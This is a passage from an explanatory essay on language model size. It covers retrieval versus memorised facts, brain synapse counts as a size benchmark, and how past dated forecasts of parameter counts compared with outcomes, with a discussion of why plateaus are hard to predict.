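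A model with a search engine doesn't need to store rare facts. Li cites earlier work by Mallen and colleagues in which models were unreliable on less popular facts but did better when they could retrieve the relevant text. If models look up rare facts, their minimum size depends on how many parameters they need for skills and common knowledge. The estimate of 7 to 280 billion parameters for Wikipedia and textbooks suggests that common knowledge doesn't require trillions. Judging by the withdrawal of GPT-4.5, few customers will pay much for better recall.

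Looking facts up isn't a perfect substitute for storing them, because a model has to know what to look for. A program that diagnoses illnesses can search for the symptoms of a rare disease only if it already links something in the case to that disease. Similarly, a mathematician who half-remembers a theorem knows to look it up. Searching also takes time, and a long chain of reasoning may need hundreds of small facts. A model could manage with a rough index of what exists and search for the details. The index would take much less space than the facts themselves, but how much less is unknown because none of these experiments measured it.

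Lookup therefore makes it plausible that everyday models will level off at a size below the 2026 flagships. It is a weaker reason to expect a plateau in models for research or diagnosis, which are often useful because they connect things nobody thought to search for.

### The brain as a target size

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and, by common estimates, 100 to 500 trillion synapses, the connections through which neurons influence one another. Learning changes the strength of a synapse much as training changes the value of a parameter, so people have long used the synapse count as a guess at how many parameters an artificial network would need to match a person. That count is 36 to 180 times the number of parameters in Kimi K3.

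Synapse counts have so far been a poor guide to how many parameters a task requires. A honeybee has around a billion synapses, so GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, had only about as many parameters as 175 honeybees have synapses, yet it could write essays. By 2026, models with at most a few trillion parameters matched or exceeded skilled people on many tests of mathematics, programming and science.

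One reason is that a synapse and a parameter hold different amounts of information, and it isn't clear which holds more. Synapses are noisy, so their strength may carry only a few bits. But the brain removes synapses it doesn't use, so a synapse's existence also carries information. Picking out one neuron among 20 billion takes about 34 bits. If the strength adds another 16, a synapse holds 50 bits, about three times as many as a 16-bit parameter. Even this overstates the parameter's capacity, since the storage experiments found only 2 to 4 usable bits in each one.

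The brain also does much besides process language. Vision takes up perhaps 30% of the human cortex, while the areas most specialized for language take up about 6%. The language areas' proportional share of the synapses would be 6 to 30 trillion, only 2 to 11 times K3's total parameter count. This calculation is crude because people use much more than their language areas when they reason about what they read.

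Models also train on far more text than a person could read. Someone who read 250 words a minute, day and night, for 80 years would read about 10 billion words. Llama 3 trained on more than a thousand times as much. Since more text can make up for fewer parameters, a network with the brain's capabilities could be considerably smaller than the brain. A transformer also applies the same parameters to every position in a passage, whereas the brain can't copy a useful circuit from one place to another.

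Most language tasks probably require far fewer than 100 trillion parameters. At 2 bits each, that many parameters could hold 14,000 times the estimated knowledge in Wikipedia and textbooks. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, going from 10 trillion to 100 trillion dense parameters would lower the loss by only about 0.008, a fifth of the reduction from 100 billion to 1 trillion.

However, models can match people on tests without matching them at work. Claude Fable 5.2 failed most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. If models also have to interpret video and control robots, they will be doing tasks that occupy much of the human brain, and nobody has established how many parameters those tasks require.

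Another reply is that learning may take more parameters than storing the result. Researchers can often remove many parameters from a trained network with little loss of performance, although a network of the smaller size would have been harder to train from scratch. The evidence from language models is mixed. Xiao and colleagues compared several pruned or distilled models with their larger originals, and only one, Gemma-2-9B, had a higher density than its original. They suspect developers hadn't trained the small versions for long enough.

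The strongest case for very large models rests on how little data the brain needs. A person learns a trade from a tiny fraction of the examples that a model sees, and Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models learn more from each token. If the brain's many synapses help it learn from so few examples, extra parameters could be useful in fields where examples are rare, even if the finished model has plenty of unused capacity. But the brain may have a better learning method, in which case copying its size would help little.

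## Dated forecasts of model size and how they turned out

Checking forecasts that give a number and a date is a way to test the growth models behind them. Between 2018 and 2021, several people predicted that neural networks would reach 100 trillion parameters by 2023 or 2024. That number appealed to them partly because the brain has about as many synapses. The largest model in both years was probably GPT-4, which reportedly has 1.8 trillion parameters. Later forecasts are more cautious, and some can't be judged yet.

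### Turchin's extrapolations

In *Assessing the future plausibility of future catastrophically dangerous AI* (2019), a study of how early dangerous AI could arrive, Alexey Turchin argued that many measures of neural networks were doubling every year and that their size was growing a little faster. Google had gone from a 1-billion-parameter image recogniser in 2012 to a 130-billion-parameter translation network in 2016. Turchin treated this as a hundredfold increase in five years and expected networks to reach 100 trillion parameters around 2024.

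The forecast growth rate was only 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, less than half the rate that Villalobos and colleagues later measured for 2018 to 2022. The forecast was still about 56 times too high, largely because it started from Google's translation network, a mixture of experts far larger than the dense language models of its time. The same growth rate applied to GPT-1, which had 117 million parameters in 2018, gives about 47 billion at the end of 2024, which is far too low.

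Turchin revised *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030* (2021) after GPT-3 was released. By his count, the GPT models had grown about a hundredfold a year, but he considered GPT-3 an outlier and estimated that language models in general were growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, starting from Megatron-Turing's 530 billion parameters in October 2021, models would reach 100 trillion parameters in early 2024. The earlier version of the article had given the same date using a different method.

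The revised article also predicts much slower growth in a second estimate. The largest networks on the leaderboard for ImageNet, an image recognition test, had grown 50- to 250-fold in eight years. Turchin wrote that reaching 100 trillion parameters at that rate would take 10 to 15 years. This forecast may still come true. A model that size would be 36 times as large as Kimi K3. Recent open-weight flagships have grown by 0.2 to 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, and at that rate a 36-fold increase would take four to eight years.

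All of these forecasts are plain exponential extrapolations. Turchin collected hyperbolic ones, but they concern population and the pace of history, not model size. The best known is from 1960, when Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted world population to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on 13 November 2026. Turchin notes that population growth had already stopped following the curve in the 1960s.

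Another, by Alexander Panov, assumes that each historical epoch is 2.67 times shorter than the one before. If the latest epoch lasted $d$ years, all future epochs together last

$$\frac{d}{2.67} + \frac{d}{2.67^2} + \dots = \frac{d}{1.67}.$$

Panov put the end date at 2004, give or take 15 years. Using 1830 and 1950 as the last two turning points moves it to about 2021, and using Turchin's choice of 1991 and 2012 moves it to 2024. A forecaster can postpone the date almost indefinitely by choosing newer turning points, so these curves don't help predict parameter counts.

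### The claims from Nvidia and Cerebras

In a keynote on 12 April 2021, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that model sizes were doubling every two and a half months, and that he expected "multi-trillion-parameter models by next year" and models of more than 100 trillion parameters by 2023 (Huang, 2021). People often attribute the 2023 forecast to Nvidia.

The doubling time matches the growth between the first and last models on Huang's slide. From ELMo, with 94 million parameters in 2018, to GPT-3, parameter counts doubled nearly 11 times in about 27 months. At that pace, models would have passed 100 trillion parameters around April 2022, so Huang was already assuming a considerable slowdown.

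His prediction for 2022 came true early if mixtures of experts count, since Alibaba presented the 10-trillion-parameter M6-10T in October 2021. No dense model came close to the predicted size. The prediction for 2023 failed unless one counts BaGuaLu's demonstration that a supercomputer could handle a model with 174 trillion parameters.

The forecast was demanding. Huang said in the same keynote that a trillion-parameter model would take three to four months to train on Selene, Nvidia's own supercomputer. A dense model a hundred times larger, trained on the same amount of text, would take 25 to 33 years on Selene, or three to four months on a hundred Selenes. The forecast was also a sales pitch, since Huang told the audience that the world would need many more of the systems Nvidia sold.

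Andrew Feldman, the head of the chip company Cerebras, made a similar claim about GPT-4 in August 2021. He told Wired, "From talking to OpenAI, GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters," and added that it would not be ready for several years. Feldman was reporting a conversation rather than extrapolating a trend, but he too had something to sell. On the same day, Cerebras announced that clusters of its machines could support models of up to 120 trillion parameters, according to VentureBeat's *Cerebras CS-2 brain-scale chip can power AI models with 120 trillion parameters* (2021).

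OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later contradicted Feldman's figure of 100 trillion parameters. GPT-4 came out 19 months after Feldman's forecast, at a price that also makes that size very unlikely. Erdil estimates that a GPT-4 that large would have had to sell for about 50 times as much, even if it ran on 2024 hardware.

The forecasts weren't independent. Turchin's 2021 revision mentions a rumour, probably originating with Feldman, that a 100-trillion-parameter GPT-4 would be ready in a few years. It also cites Cerebras's hardware claims as a reason to expect faster growth.

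### Shapiro's tables

David Shapiro, a systems engineer, calculated the most extreme projection in February 2021. *Moore's Law, but on Spice* (daveshap, 2021) starts from Turing-NLG, GPT-3 and Switch, each about ten times larger than the one before, and puts the growth at roughly tenfold every three months. At that pace, models would reach 1,600 trillion parameters by the end of 2021. Shapiro doubted this would happen. He thought a few technical breakthroughs had caused the jump and that growth would slow down a lot once their novelty wore off.

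The rate was also miscalculated. Turing-NLG came out three months before GPT-3, and Switch came out eight months after it, so tenfold growth took about five and a half months on average. At that rate, models would have reached roughly 180 trillion parameters by the end of the year.

In Shapiro's more cautious tables, size doubles or quadruples every year from Switch onward. The next table compares these forecasts with the others. For 2026 it uses Kimi K3, the largest model with published weights.

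| Forecast | Made | Predicted parameters | Implied growth, orders of magnitude per year | Outcome | Too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turchin, first version | late 2018 | 100 trillion around 2024 | 0.4 | 1.8 trillion (GPT-4, reported) | 56 times |
| Shapiro, tenfold every three months | February 2021 | 1,600 trillion by end of 2021 | more than 3 | 10 trillion (M6-10T) | 160 times |
| Shapiro, fourfold a year | February 2021 | 1,638 trillion in 2026 | 0.6 | 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 585 times |
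| Shapiro, doubling every year | February 2021 | 51 trillion in 2026 | 0.3 | 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 18 times |
| Huang | April 2021 | 100 trillion by 2023 | 0.8 to 1.1 | 1.8 trillion (GPT-4, reported) | 56 times |
| Feldman | August 2021 | 100 trillion for GPT-4 | none | 1.8 trillion (reported) | 56 times |
| Turchin, revised | late 2021 | 100 trillion by 2024 | 1.0 | 1.8 trillion (GPT-4, reported) | 56 times |

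Shapiro correctly predicted that growth would slow, but even the doubling he considered modest was far too fast. If GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, Li's revised central estimate, Shapiro's forecast is still 11 times too high. All the extrapolations were based on record models, several of them sparse, and on the assumption that the next records would follow at a similar pace. Exponential growth alone was enough to make them all too high.

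### Erdil's forecasts

Ege Erdil made his forecasts for Epoch AI on 13 December 2024, when leading models had been shrinking for more than a year. He expected the shrinkage to end, and at least among open-weight models it did two weeks later, when DeepSeek released V3.

Erdil gave an 80% probability that most next-generation models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, would have more parameters than GPT-4. He expected these models in the first half of 2025.

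| Model | Released | Size | Larger than 1.8 trillion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | about 3 trillion, according to Thompson | yes |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | secret, but OpenAI's largest at the time | very likely |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 400 billion | no |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | secret | unknown |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | secret, with estimates of 1.3 and 2.0 trillion | unknown |

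The sizes of the models Erdil named are secret. GPT-5 may well be smaller than GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes GPT-5 as the first GPT model to break the pattern of ever larger releases. It quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic and considered this a disaster. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that GPT-5 might have fewer total parameters than the Chinese open models, because it probably uses more of its parameters for each token.

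Li's factual test suggests the opposite when applied to both models, because the revised line puts GPT-5 at about three times the size of GPT-4. Erdil's forecast was probably right, but outsiders can't confirm it.

Erdil also gave a 60% probability that the largest leading models would then grow less than tenfold over three years. That period ends between February and August 2028, depending on which release starts it. Tenfold growth in three years is 0.33 orders of magnitude a year, about the pace between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so he thought growth would probably not return to that pace.

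As of December 2026, no known model has exceeded the limit. Starting from Grok-3's 3 trillion parameters, a leading model would need 30 trillion to do so. The highest published range for GPT-5.5 is 3.2 to 28.7 trillion, which Thompson reports from Li's first estimate.

The final result is hard to predict. Three years of growth at the pace of the open-weight flagships would multiply sizes by 4 to 16, a range that includes the limit. At the rate of growth between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, sizes would increase about 50-fold over the same period by Li's revised estimates, but only 1.5-fold by Benjamin and Lawrence's. Unless companies disclose more, people may still disagree in 2028 about whether Erdil was right.

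### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Few people seem to have published dated forecasts of parameter counts since then, partly because developers keep the numbers secret and governments regulate by training compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed legal compute thresholds by the end of 2028. Its 90% intervals are 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶.

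These numbers are a poor guide to model size. A dense model trained with 10²⁶ operations could have about 900 billion parameters under Chinchilla's rule or about 90 billion with heavy overtraining, and both would count equally towards the forecast.

According to Electronic Specifier's *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up*, the research firm Omdia found in spring 2026 that the parameter counts of the largest models had grown only about 5% a year since 2021, after growing more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021. Omdia's finding wasn't a forecast, but extrapolating from it would have produced a poor one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had 1.6 trillion parameters in April 2026, and growth of 5% a year would have added about 20 billion by July. Kimi K3 had 1.2 trillion more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

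### Why a plateau is hard to date in advance

Suppose that size follows a logistic curve with ceiling $K$, early growth rate $r$ and midpoint $t_0$, the date at which it reaches half the ceiling:

$$S(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}} \approx K e^{-r t_0}\, e^{rt} \quad \text{long before } t_0.$$

Early data determine the growth rate $r$ and the product $Ke^{-rt_0}$, but not the ceiling $K$ and midpoint $t_0$ separately, so a ceiling a hundred times higher with a later midpoint fits equally well. The date of the midpoint is less certain when growth is slower. The two midpoints are 2.2 years apart at 0.9 orders of magnitude a year and nearly seven years apart at 0.3.

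The bend is also hard to detect once it has begun. At its midpoint, a logistic curve is only a factor of two, or 0.3 orders of magnitude, below the original exponential. If individual models scatter around the trend by an order of magnitude, detecting that gap at two standard errors takes about 44 models from around that date, even if the earlier trend is known exactly. Villalobos and colleagues had about 32 models a year. At their growth rate, the curve goes from 10% to 90% of its ceiling in about two years, so growth would be close to levelling off by the time the bend was detectable.

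When a business decision stops the growth in model size, the stop can't be predicted from earlier sizes, which follow the old trend until the decision. Shortly after GPT-4's release, Altman compared the race for more parameters to the earlier race for higher processor clock speeds, according to The Decoder. He knew OpenAI's plans, so he didn't need to extrapolate from a trend. His comparison held until OpenAI released GPT-4.5. Outsiders learned of the change late, and Erdil's article on shrinking model sizes appeared 21 months after GPT-4.

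Estimates of when growth will start to slow can depend heavily on the method, as in a debate about AI capabilities rather than model size. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long human experts take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and its logistic fit put the midpoint, after which growth slows, far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to 15 of the models METR had measured and got a midpoint of 6 June 2025, already in the past.

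Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the two teams measured error. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the time horizon, so a 10% miss counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised squared error in the horizon itself, so a 10% miss on a 200-minute horizon counts 10,000 times as much as a 10% miss on a 2-minute one. As a result, the few newest models largely determine their curve.

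Ge and colleagues also tried a model in which capability is the product of two logistic curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. The curves' midpoints were 21 November 2024 and 6 June 2026. They proved that a product of staggered logistic curves can keep growing rapidly until the last curve bends, and then levels off. This model's forecast stayed close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattened.

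The paper acknowledged that it tested its curves on the same data used to fit them, and that its model had more adjustable constants than METR's. It was meant to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of its own. Capabilities kept improving through late 2026, so a midpoint in June 2025 didn't mean that a plateau was close.

Their model is built to level off unless another breakthrough arrives, and they left it to experts in the field to judge whether one will. Forecasts of model size have the same weakness. Someone who fitted a logistic curve to dense models in 2023 would have found a ceiling near 540 billion parameters, but could not have predicted from those data that developers would switch to mixtures of experts and pass a trillion.
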